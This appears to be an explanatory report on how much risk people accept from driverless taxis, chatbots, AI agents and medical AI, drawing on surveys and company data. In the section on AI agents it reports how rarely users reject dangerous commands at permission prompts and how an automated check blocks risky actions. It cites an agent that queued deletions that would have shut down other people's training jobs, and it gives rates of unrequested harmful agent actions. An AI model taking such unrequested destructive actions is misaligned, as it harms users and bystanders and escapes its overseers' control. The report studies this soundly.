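### How many people ride in driverless taxis?

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. In May 2024 it provided about 50,000 paid rides a week. Levin's *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reports that the number had reached 250,000 by April 2025 and 500,000 by March 2026.

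Growth has been less dramatic since then. Sacra's *Waymo*, a profile for investors, puts the service at more than 500,000 trips a week on November 4, 2026, with about 4,000 cars in 14 cities. Waymo was aiming for 1 million rides a week by the end of the year. California's figures are more precise because the state regulator publishes ride data. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September, 50% more than a year earlier.

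Most Americans have never taken such a ride and don't want to. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026, and Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reports the results:

| Comfort with riding in a driverless car | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Extremely or very comfortable | 7% |
| Somewhat comfortable | 16% |
| Not too or not at all comfortable | 71% |

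The 71% includes 43% who would not be comfortable at all. Discomfort was common across age groups, incomes and regions, but people who had ridden in a driverless car were much more comfortable with the idea.

Only 5% said they had ever ridden in one, and this may be too high. It would mean about 13 million American adults, but Sacra mentions a total of just over 20 million driverless Waymo trips, many of which must have been taken by repeat customers. Shared rides and other companies' services would add riders, but some respondents may have counted a ride in a supervised Tesla.

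The national figures for comfort and ridership are compatible. About 23% of adults would be at least somewhat comfortable in a driverless car, more than four times the share who say they have ridden in one. Waymo could fill its current fleet many times over with people who are already comfortable with the idea. In some cities it also began with people who had asked to ride. Waymo says it carried more than 100,000 people from its interest list in Houston and nearly 150,000 in Dallas before opening the service to everyone.

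### How does Waymo compare its cars with human drivers?

Waymo publishes a comparison of its cars with human drivers, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. Its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, which makes Waymo about 5.6 times as safe by this measure. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less frequent.

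Waymo's data in the comparison come from crash reports that federal rules require it to file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Companies that operate driverless cars must report any crash in which someone alleges an injury or an airbag deploys. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault or whether the injured person was in its car, in another vehicle or on the street.

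To estimate the crash rate for human drivers, Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of total mileage from the counties where it operates, keeping only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. Crash rates are generally higher in dense city centers, so comparing downtown taxis with a whole county would bias the comparison against the taxis.

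Next, Waymo raises the human rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates people don't report to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74%. Its cars would be 3.8 times as safe, just below the range people ask for in surveys. Some correction is clearly right, because Waymo has to report its injury crashes and human drivers often don't. But the 32% is a national estimate, and reporting may be better or worse in Waymo's cities.

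Crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent. Waymo does not correct these figures for unreported crashes, so the result does not depend on an estimate of underreporting. If human drivers fail to report some of these crashes too, the true reduction is larger.

Careless comparisons can also make Waymo look bad. In the third quarter of 2026 its cars had 6.0 collisions per million miles in California, Hubbard reports, almost twice the 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in police records for the whole United States. The California figure includes any contact, however minor, whereas most human drivers don't call the police about a scraped bumper. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported to NHTSA, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mile an hour.

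### How much do the results vary?

The national average hides large differences between cities:

| Area | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 10.0 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 7.9 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 6.2 |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 3.5 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 2.9 |
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 | 5.6 |

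Most of this variation comes from human drivers. Their estimated crash rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo's rate is fairly similar everywhere. A car can therefore meet a threshold such as "five times as safe as a human" in one city and fail it in another, even if its passengers face nearly the same risk in both.

The reduction in injury crashes also varied by crash type. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 93% fewer with pedestrians, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

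The figures also combine the risk to passengers with the risk to everyone else. Someone deciding whether to ride may care most about crashes violent enough to set off an airbag in the taxi itself. These were 95% less frequent than in human-driven cars, which makes Waymo about 22 times as safe by that measure. A pedestrian would care more about the 93% figure.

### Can Waymo's figures be trusted?

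Waymo produced the comparison itself. Its researchers published the methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the crash and mileage data to check the calculations. Critics still want more independent evaluation because much of the evidence comes from Waymo or from studies with its partners (Quartz, 2026, drawing on reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*).

One of those partners, the reinsurance company Swiss Re, compared insurance claims across 25 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers overall. Compared with human drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%. This second comparison partly answers the complaint that it is unfair to compare new driverless cars with old human-driven ones. It doesn't separate sober, attentive drivers from drunk or distracted ones, and Waymo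 says nobody has good data on how many miles each group drives.

Another possible bias is that Waymo's taxis often have nobody inside to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least one occupant. In California, the taxis drove 47.9% of their miles without a rider in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo replies that an empty car can still hurt people outside it, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes that set off airbags fell as much as crashes that caused injuries, so empty cars probably explain only a small part of the reduction.

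Waymo's cars also drive in places the company has mapped in advance, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The published comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven relatively few miles on freeways. The same reduction may not hold on an icy rural highway.

### What do the figures show about deaths?

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful result. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the published percentages imply that Waymo had about three, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Waymo's count could easily have been one or seven by chance. If the human estimate is exactly right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in these crashes runs from about 85% to 99%.

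Deaths are much rarer still. If human drivers on these streets had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would average 2.7 over 271 million miles. An equally dangerous taxi fleet would still have a 7% chance of covering that distance without a fatal crash, so even a record of no fatal crashes would not quite meet the usual standard of proof that the fleet was safer.

With the same assumed rate, showing that the cars were five times as safe would require 1.5 billion miles of driving without a fatal crash, about five and a half times the distance in Waymo's comparison. Any fatal crash would increase the distance required.

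Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the human drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This makes sense, since speeding, alcohol and distraction cause many deaths and the software is free of all three. But a simulation of human crashes cannot reveal crashes that only a machine would cause.

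Waymo's cars have sometimes failed in unfamiliar ways. Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) describes a federal investigation into cars that drove improperly near stopped school buses in Austin. Waymo said it had updated the software, but that the update was not a complete fix because every situation with a bus is different. The injury record so far gives little information about such rare mistakes.

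### Are the taxis as safe as people ask?

Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is an average improvement of 5.6 times, which is more than the 4.0 times that people in South Korea wanted for injuries and the 2.4 times that people in China wanted. Its result in Los Angeles falls between those two figures. The average is also slightly above the four- to fivefold improvement that people in the two countries wanted for deaths, but Waymo's data can't yet be used to test whether it has reduced deaths by that much.

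The taxis may still fall short of what most people in the 2021 British survey wanted. Waymo compares its cars with the average driver, which cannot show that they are much safer than the safest human driver, and no car is likely to avoid serious collisions forever.

So a person can demand that self-driving cars be five times as safe as human drivers and then take a Waymo without being inconsistent. But taking a ride doesn't show that someone has checked the statistics and found them good enough, since passengers who had never heard of the data could take the same rides.

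Some people seem willing to ride in Tesla's driverless taxis without such evidence. By the end of September 2026, the cars had driven only about 2 million miles with no human driver, most of them in the previous three months. At the rates Waymo uses for human drivers, people would have about 0.4 serious crashes over that distance, so even a record of no crashes would show almost nothing about the risk of serious injury. Tesla had also started using the Cybercab, which it designed as a taxi, in Austin. NHTSA had sent the company 21 requests about how it had certified that the car met federal safety standards, and the answers were not due until October 30.

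### What else do riders want?

Waymo's marketing gives some idea of what it thinks riders value. The company advertises its safety record, but the membership it sells to frequent riders for a monthly fee offers priority pickups and 10% of each fare back as credit (Waymo, 2026). These riders have presumably already decided that the cars are safe enough, so Waymo competes for more of their trips on waiting time and price.

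Testimonials on Waymo's blog mention privacy and independence. A teenager in Nashville enjoyed playing loud music alone in the car, and his mother no longer had to rearrange her plans to pick him up. An organization of blind people in Texas welcomed a taxi that would reliably accept guide dogs, and the head of an epilepsy charity praised the service as an option for people whose condition limits their ability to drive. These comments show that the benefit can be much larger for some people than for others, and someone who can't drive may reasonably accept a risk that a car owner would refuse. Waymo chose the comments, however, so they don't show how common such reasons are.

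Ridership figures are also consistent with convenience mattering to riders. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026, and weekly rides in California fell in May and June. Rides stayed low in July and August, then rose about 24% in September, after freeway access had gradually returned. Hubbard thinks the pause may explain the dip, although Waymo's service area was also growing.

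By comparison, bad news about safety had no obvious effect on Waymo's national ridership in early 2026. In January, federal regulators opened investigations into the school bus incidents and into a Waymo that had hit a child at low speed near a California school. The company gave about 400,000 rides a week in February and 500,000 in March. But it opened in four more cities during this period, so some existing customers could have left without the total falling.

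### Why is driver assistance the harder case?

Driver assistance has no safety record comparable to Waymo's. The best independent studies found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, yet three-quarters of Tesla's new North American customers get it with their car.

One explanation is that the surveys asked about cars that take over driving completely, while a driver using FSD can still grab the wheel. Most drivers believe they are better than average, so they may see their own supervision as the main safeguard and the software as an aid. Someone who thinks this way could use FSD but refuse to ride in a driverless car with the same software.

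Buyers may also compare the system with their own driving rather than with an ideal self-driving car. The studies by IIHS and the Highway Loss Data Institute did not find that partial automation makes crashes more common. A driver who wants a more relaxing trip may be satisfied if the system is no more dangerous than driving without it, even if it does not prevent crashes. If so, subscribers are willing to pay for comfort while the effect on safety remains uncertain, and their subscriptions are weak evidence of how much additional danger they would accept.

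Many subscribers may think the question of FSD's safety has already been settled. If so, better information might change their behavior. Researchers could test this by surveying subscribers on how they think FSD's crash rate compares with that of human drivers, telling them what independent studies have found, and then checking how many cancel.

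## How far do people rely on chatbots and AI agents they say they distrust?

A chatbot user, like a driver with driver assistance, has to watch for the system's mistakes. About half of American adults use chatbots, but only about a fifth trust AI-generated information most of the time. These figures can be consistent, partly because most people with no trust at all in AI don't use it. Someone who expects mistakes can also save time by using a chatbot for tasks where mistakes matter little. The use of AI agents is stronger evidence of risk tolerance, because users decide what an agent may do without asking permission. Many programmers who use Anthropic's coding agent let it run commands they never look at.

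### Do the same people use AI and distrust it?

In the February 2026 Pew survey that also covered driverless cars, 49% of US adults said they use chatbots, including 24% who use them daily (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*). In 2024, 33% said they used chatbots, although Pew worded the question differently. Only 16% of adults expect AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40% expect a negative one.

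In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 51% of American adults surveyed in March 2026 said they had used AI to research topics they were curious about, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, about the same as before. Even if that entire 21% used AI for research, another 30% of adults, or 59% of those who used it for research, did so without that level of trust.

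Another 27% said they could hardly ever trust the information, and 27% volunteered that they had never used AI tools. The two groups could be the same people, so the totals don't show whether anyone with very low trust uses AI.

NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) breaks trust down by use, based on a November 2025 survey of 1,090 American adults:

| Personal use of AI | Share of adults | Some or a lot of trust | Not much trust | No trust at all |
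|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 21% | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| Weekly | 16% | 73% | 25% | 1% |
| Occasional | 26% | 56% | 35% | 12% |
| Never | 38% | 20% | 37% | 43% |

Together, the columns show that about a third of users have little or no trust in AI's information, and most of these are occasional users. Roughly four in five people with no trust never use AI in their personal lives. Distrust may keep people from using AI, or using it may make them more trusting, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

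Ipsos' *People don't trust AI tools, but use them anyway* gives a much higher figure, with two in three American AI users saying they don't trust the tools but use them anyway. Much of the disagreement between polls probably comes from whether pollsters count people with moderate trust as trusting or distrusting AI. NORC grouped the 45% of adults who had "some trust" with those who had a lot, while Quinnipiac grouped the 49% who trusted AI "only some of the time" with those who hardly ever did.

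People outside the United States also use chatbots without saying they trust them. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) draws on a survey in 48 markets, where 44% of people who use chatbots for news trust the news they provide, compared with 17% of people who don't use them for news. Use is also higher in markets where trust is higher. More than half of users still did not express trust, which may reflect low trust in news generally as much as low trust in chatbots, since only 37% of all respondents trust most news most of the time.

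AI use varies widely between countries. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, based on a survey in 47 countries, reports that 80% of people in emerging economies regularly use AI on purpose, compared with 58% in advanced economies. In the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), the researcher Amy Ross Arguedas says that 14% of South Koreans had used a chatbot for news in the past week, compared with 4% of people in the UK.

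### Which kinds of distrust can use contradict?

Polls about AI mix at least three attitudes: trust in its answers, worry about its effect on society, and willingness to accept personal risk.

Trusting an answer means believing it is accurate. Someone who trusts AI only some of the time contradicts herself if she acts on an important answer without checking it, but not if she only asks a chatbot a question.

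Worry about AI's effect on society is a prediction about what will happen as AI spreads. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% of Americans said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025, and 9% said it does more good than harm. In the same survey, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade. Using a chatbot doesn't contradict this worry, because one person can't save those jobs by giving it up.

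Young adults use chatbots heavily but are pessimistic about AI. In the Pew survey, 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults, yet those under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society. Many people use AI despite worrying about it, but frequent users are more optimistic overall. NORC found that 66% of daily users expected AI to make society better, compared with 19% of people who never used it.

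Many users also find chatbots helpful, whatever effect they expect chatbots to have on society. Pew found that 30% of adults thought chatbots helped their own productivity and 5% thought they hurt it. Since half of adults use chatbots, about 60% of users thought chatbots helped and 10% thought they hurt.

People's use of chatbots could most directly contradict what they say about the risks they would accept for themselves. They would have to name a limit, such as one wrong answer in 50, and then knowingly use a chatbot that was wrong more often. Researchers asked for such limits in the surveys about self-driving cars, but Pew, Quinnipiac and Gallup report none for chatbots. The closest result is Quinnipiac's finding that 55% expect AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, but those respondents may have been thinking of scams or lost jobs rather than wrong answers.

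### Why would anyone use a tool they distrust?

Suppose an office worker believes that one in five of a chatbot's answers is wrong, and tells a pollster that she trusts AI only some of the time. She can find an answer herself in 30 minutes without making mistakes, or get one from the chatbot in two minutes. If she spends another five minutes checking the chatbot's answer, she catches nine out of ten errors. When she catches one, she does the work herself.

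If acting on a wrong answer costs her *L* minutes, the average cost of each option in minutes is

Doing it herself: 30

Chatbot without checking: 2 + 0.2 × *L*

Chatbot with checking: 2 + 5 + (0.2 × 0.9 × 30) + (0.2 × 0.1 × *L*) = 12.4 + 0.02 × *L*

Her best choice depends on what a mistake would cost:

| Cost of a mistake | Herself | Chatbot, unchecked | Chatbot, checked | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
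| 20 minutes | 30 | 6 | 12.8 | Chatbot, unchecked |
| 5 hours | 30 | 62 | 18.4 | Chatbot, checked |
| 100 hours | 30 | 1,202 | 132.4 | Herself |

She should start checking the chatbot's answers when a mistake would waste about an hour, and stop using it when a mistake would waste about 15 hours. Her opinion of its accuracy doesn't change, and her choices are consistent with it, though a pollster would count her as a distrustful user.

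An observer can learn more from whether she checks the chatbot's answers than from whether she uses it. Leaving an answer unchecked when a mistake would lose her five hours would make sense only if she thought fewer than about 2% of answers were wrong. Otherwise, she would be careless or would have misjudged how much time a mistake would take up. The observer would need to know which explanation was true before calling her behavior tolerance for risk.

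### How often do people check the answers?

People's uses for chatbots give a rough idea of what they have at stake. In the Pew survey, 42% of adults used them to search for information, and 38% of employed adults used them for work. Only 13% used them for news, 10% for emotional support and 4% for companionship. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* found 2% of adults often got news this way and 7% sometimes did.

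These low numbers don't show that people are avoiding risk, since many may not want a chatbot for company. More people used chatbots for medical advice (20%) than for news, although a mistake in medical advice can do much more harm.

Evidence on whether people check chatbots' answers is thinner and comes mostly from what people say they do. In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 markets, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news. Of those users, 42% said they always or often click through to the original news source, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The Reuters Institute put the share who do so at 4% of all respondents, which includes people who don't use chatbots for news.

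Chatbot users sometimes click on a source for reasons other than checking it. About half of those who click through want more detail. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that 44% click through to verify facts and 43% to check the source. The share of users who regularly check facts this way is therefore probably below 42%.

National Law Review's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* describes a less reliable private survey, which found that 17.4% of AI users always verify the information AI gives them and about 12% rarely or never do. Most users would then fall in between, as the worked example would predict. Only 14% of daily users always verify, perhaps because they have learned which answers they can rely on, or because they have stopped paying attention.

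Ross Arguedas warns that people may misremember how often they click through, or give the answer that sounds more responsible. These biases are less likely to explain why people admit to not checking. In the Australian part of the 47-country study, KPMG (2025) found that 57% of workers surveyed had relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy, and 59% had made mistakes at work because of AI. The figures don't show how often either happened or how serious the consequences were, which could differ greatly between an unchecked internal email and an unchecked contract.

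Judging whether people check answers enough also requires knowing how often the answers are wrong. No single error rate applies to "AI" in the polls' sense of the word, because the rate depends on the model, the question and whether the chatbot looks up sources. A person may therefore be right to trust one answer and doubt the next.

The data on complete tasks is better. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Novices' sessions reached at least partial success 77% of the time, compared with 91% to 92% for people with intermediate or greater expertise. Hard evidence of full success, such as passing tests, was much rarer, at 15% for novices and 28% to 33% for the others. An AI model judged the outcomes from transcripts, and Anthropic could not see whether people later used the work.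 Because these rates measure success on tasks, they can't be used as estimates of the accuracy of factual answers.

### Do warnings make people more careful?

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people respond to false but plausible answers. It distinguishes skepticism (thinking an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A person can be skeptical of an answer and still rely on it.

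General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice about as often as students who did not. In another, researchers tried to make people think about where information came from. People became more skeptical of AI in general but were influenced just as much by specific AI-generated false claims. A poll taken afterward could have recorded lower trust even though people relied on the false claims as much as before.

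Noticeable inconsistencies and sources were more effective at reducing people's reliance on wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources help because they make checking easier. If a check took the user in the worked example one minute instead of five, it would be worth checking any answer whose error would lose her more than about 36 minutes, down from 58. She would look more careful to an observer, although her willingness to bear risk would be the same.

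Explanations instead made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, perhaps because an explained answer feels complete. In an experiment on choosing cars, people who searched with an AI model reported a more satisfying experience even when their decisions were less accurate. Satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that users have noticed the risk and accepted it.

Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising than giving a general warning. In experiments on three kinds of task, this helped people spot errors and rely on AI more appropriately. Blanchard and colleagues caution that few studies directly measured skepticism or whether people checked the AI's output, and that few took place in real settings. Still, the evidence gives reason to doubt that people who keep using a chatbot after seeing a warning have given informed consent to its mistakes.

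### How much do people let AI agents do without asking?

A chatbot's wrong answer usually does harm only if the user acts on it. An agent can delete a file or send an email itself, so its user has to decide beforehand which actions need approval. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) describes three settings that Anthropic's Claude chatbot offers for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked".

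Permission settings for AI agents measure risk tolerance more directly than a count of chatbot users does, because the user sets the limit. A programmer might let an agent read any file but require it to ask before deleting one. Choosing that setting is similar to stating how much risk she would accept, except that her own files are at stake.

Experienced Claude Code users give the agent more freedom, according to Anthropic data reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also increased with experience, from about 5% of work steps to 9%.

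Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, people are changing how they supervise more than they are becoming less cautious. But people who were comfortable with the agent from the start may also have been more likely to stay for 750 sessions, which would partly explain the rise.

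Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. As of June 2026, almost half of command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands to run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command. When prompts did appear, users approved 97% of them.

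A 97% approval rate could be sensible if almost every command is harmless. To test how closely people read approval prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Pressing "approve" is therefore weak evidence that someone has considered a risk and accepted it.

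The result also makes bypassing the prompts look less risky. If people approve 86.4% of dangerous commands anyway, turning the prompts off increases the number that run by only about 16%. Someone who bypasses them may be taking little more risk than a colleague who approves them all day without reading them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites the argument that current designs leave users with either approval fatigue or uncontrolled autonomy.

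The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also published the results to support a change to its product. Auto mode, its alternative to manual approval, uses an automated check to block risky actions and stopped 89% of the same dangerous commands. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so some of that difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

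People supervise an agent's goals and plans much more closely than its individual steps. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, but only 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions. Rejecting a plan isn't necessarily a safety decision, since the user may just want a different design. In the 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

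Bad experiences with an AI agent can lead people to give it less freedom. In a user study for *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), participants became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made errors.

A setting shows a user's own tolerance for risk only if the user chose it. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, so later usage figures will partly reflect the company's choice. Employers can also choose the setting. According to Anthropic, its customer Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

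Agents can also put bystanders at risk. In one case at Anthropic, an agent queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of chips, but auto mode stopped it. Anyone waiting for the results would have borne the loss without having chosen the agent's permissions.

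## How much error do people accept from medical AI?

Members of the Swedish public say that AI should miss no emergencies when it assesses patients with chest pain, though nurses miss about one in six. Yet about a third of American adults asked a chatbot for health advice in the past year, and tests have found that chatbots often misjudge how urgently someone needs care. Many of these users also saw a clinician, and some could not afford a doctor, so the findings conflict less than they seem to.

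### How accurate do people want medical AI to be?

For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) mailed a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden. It described triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care) for chest pain, triage for sore throats, and spotting heart attacks on an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Participants read how well humans do each task, then gave the largest number of cases an AI should be allowed to miss or refer needlessly. The response rate was 45% among physicians and 31% among the public.

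Their answers can be expressed as sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of true cases of an illness or emergency that a test or system catches. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears. For chest pain, the nurse in the questionnaire had a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 34%. Physicians wanted AI to reach a sensitivity of 95% and the public wanted 100%, while both wanted a specificity of 50%. The pattern was similar for the other two tasks, where both groups also wanted AI to outperform humans.

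Suppose 1,000 people with chest pain call for advice, and 50 of them are having an emergency:

| | Emergencies missed | Needless referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 8 | 627 |
| AI that physicians want | 2 or 3 | 475 |
| AI that the public wants | 0 | 475 |
| Referring everyone | 0 | 950 |

Physicians wanted the system to miss about a third as many emergencies as the nurse, a somewhat smaller improvement than people in China and South Korea wanted from self-driving cars. Members of the public wanted it to miss none, so their demand can't be written as a ratio. But they were fairly tolerant of false alarms. With the system they wanted, nine out of ten people referred would not be having an emergency.

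People seem to accept more errors when less is at stake. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* describes an informal poll of 44 radiology staff at a Danish hospital about reports on knee osteoarthritis. On average, they would accept mistakes in 11.3% of reports by humans and 6.8% of reports by AI. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 30% of Australian dermatologists said AI should make no more errors than the best-performing dermatologist before anyone uses it to support diagnosis.

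### Why is it hard to miss nothing?

Arvidsson points out in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* that an AI could easily catch every serious disease by declaring everyone sick. It is harder to catch every disease and also clear the people who are healthy.

A triage system can give each caller a score for how likely an emergency is, and refer everyone above some threshold. Most emergencies will score high, but a heart attack that feels like indigestion may score lower than many harmless pains. With made-up scores for the same 1,000 callers, the choice of threshold might look like this:

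| Refer everyone who scores at least | Emergencies missed | Needless referrals |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 200 |
| 30 | 1 | 500 |
| 10 | 0 | 850 |

Lowering the threshold from 60 to 30 catches four more emergencies but leads to 300 more needless referrals. Catching the last emergency requires another 350. These referrals also do harm by filling emergency departments and exposing people to worry and unnecessary tests.

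Real systems face the same problem. *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm* tested a model on two large groups of European patients who came to hospital with a suspected heart attack. At the threshold for ruling out a heart attack, the model caught about 97.5% of heart attacks but cleared only 14% of patients in one group and 19% in the other. Adding a blood test for heart damage made the model better at distinguishing patients who were having a heart attack from those who weren't. Better information of this kind can reduce both types of error, whereas moving the threshold reduces one type by increasing the other.

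Developers sometimes make the opposite choice and accept more missed cases to avoid false alarms. *Artificial Intelligence for the Detection of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy From Standard Electrocardiogram* describes an algorithm for a rare heart disease that caught only 58% of cases but raised no false alarms. At most 1.4% of people have the disease, so in mass screening even a small rate of false alarms could overwhelm clinics.

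Some systems come close to what the Swedish physicians wanted, though for other tasks. According to *Current landscape and research gaps in artificial intelligence for ophthalmic nursing*, a triage system for eye emergencies had a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 42.4%, compared with 96.4% and 25.1% for triage nurses on the same patients. The system missed slightly more urgent cases but raised fewer false alarms. Neither the system nor the nurses would meet the Swedish public's standard for chest pain.

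Nobody could prove that a system met that standard, either. As with fatal crashes in driverless taxis, a clean record can't rule out rare failures. A system that caught all 3,000 emergencies in a trial might still miss 1 in 1,000.

### Do patients care more about accuracy or about having a doctor present?

The Swedish participants could ask for fewer misses without giving anything up, but participants in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) had to make trade-offs. The researchers surveyed 3,000 American adults, mostly in December 2024, and asked them to imagine having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. A booth at a medical facility would photograph the rash, and an AI would give an initial diagnosis.

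Each person saw six pairs of visits and picked one from each pair. The researchers varied the features of the visits at random, so they could estimate how much each feature changed the chance that someone would choose a visit:

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
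| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No FDA approval | +11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | No Mayo Clinic certification | +11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No local certification | +7.8 |

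Bracic and colleagues conclude that accuracy mattered most, which is true across the full range of accuracy they tested. Much of that effect comes from people avoiding an AI that is worse than a general practitioner. Moving from an AI as good as a general practitioner to one better than a specialist added 13.4 points, less than having a clinician present did.

The experiment can't show how much error people would accept. Every visit involved AI and cost the same, so nobody could refuse the AI or pay more to avoid it. A rash is also much less frightening than chest pain. In the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, Bracic says the method captures patients' choices rather than what they say is important in the abstract. But the choices were hypothetical, so they are evidence of stated tolerance.

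### How many people ask chatbots about their health?

KFF (2026), an American health policy research organization, surveyed 1,343 adults in February and March 2026. In the previous year, 32% had used AI for health advice, including 29% who had asked about physical health and 16% about mental health. Over the same period, 80% had sought information from a health professional and 68% from a search engine.

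About 16% of all adults had asked AI to help them decide whether to see a doctor or seek medical care, which is the same kind of decision as the nurse's in the Swedish questionnaire. Slightly more, 19%, had asked it to explain a test result or diagnosis.

Among those who asked AI about physical health, 58% later saw a clinician, who had a chance to correct any mistake. The rest, about 12% of all adults, did not. Some of them may have learned, correctly, that a cold would pass without treatment, so skipping the doctor isn't always a risk. People who asked about mental health followed up with a professional less often (42%).

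Speed was the most common motive, with 65% of users calling it a major reason. Nineteen percent said the same of cost, and 18% of lacking a regular provider or an appointment. Only 18% said a major reason was that AI's information was as reliable as a health professional's, although most called this at least a minor reason. Many people therefore seem to use chatbots for health information without believing that chatbots are as reliable as doctors.

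There is a similar gap between worry and behavior on privacy. Of all adults, 77% were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, yet 41% of those who used AI for health had uploaded their own information, such as test results or a doctor's notes. Most of those who did were also concerned, but only a quarter were very concerned. They may have thought a clear explanation of a blood test was worth the risk.

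A second KFF poll, in May 2026, found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024 (KFF, 2026). The share who never did fell from 63% to 41%, according to KFF's full results.

In the Swedish survey, only about one in ten members of the public had ever used AI for health advice, so those who demanded perfect triage were mostly not users. Comparing their answers with the behavior of American users can't show that anyone acts contrary to what they say.

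### How accurate is the advice in users' hands?

A chatbot that is able to give the right answer can still fail to help the person using it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios to act out. Participants had to name the conditions they might have and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three AI models or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

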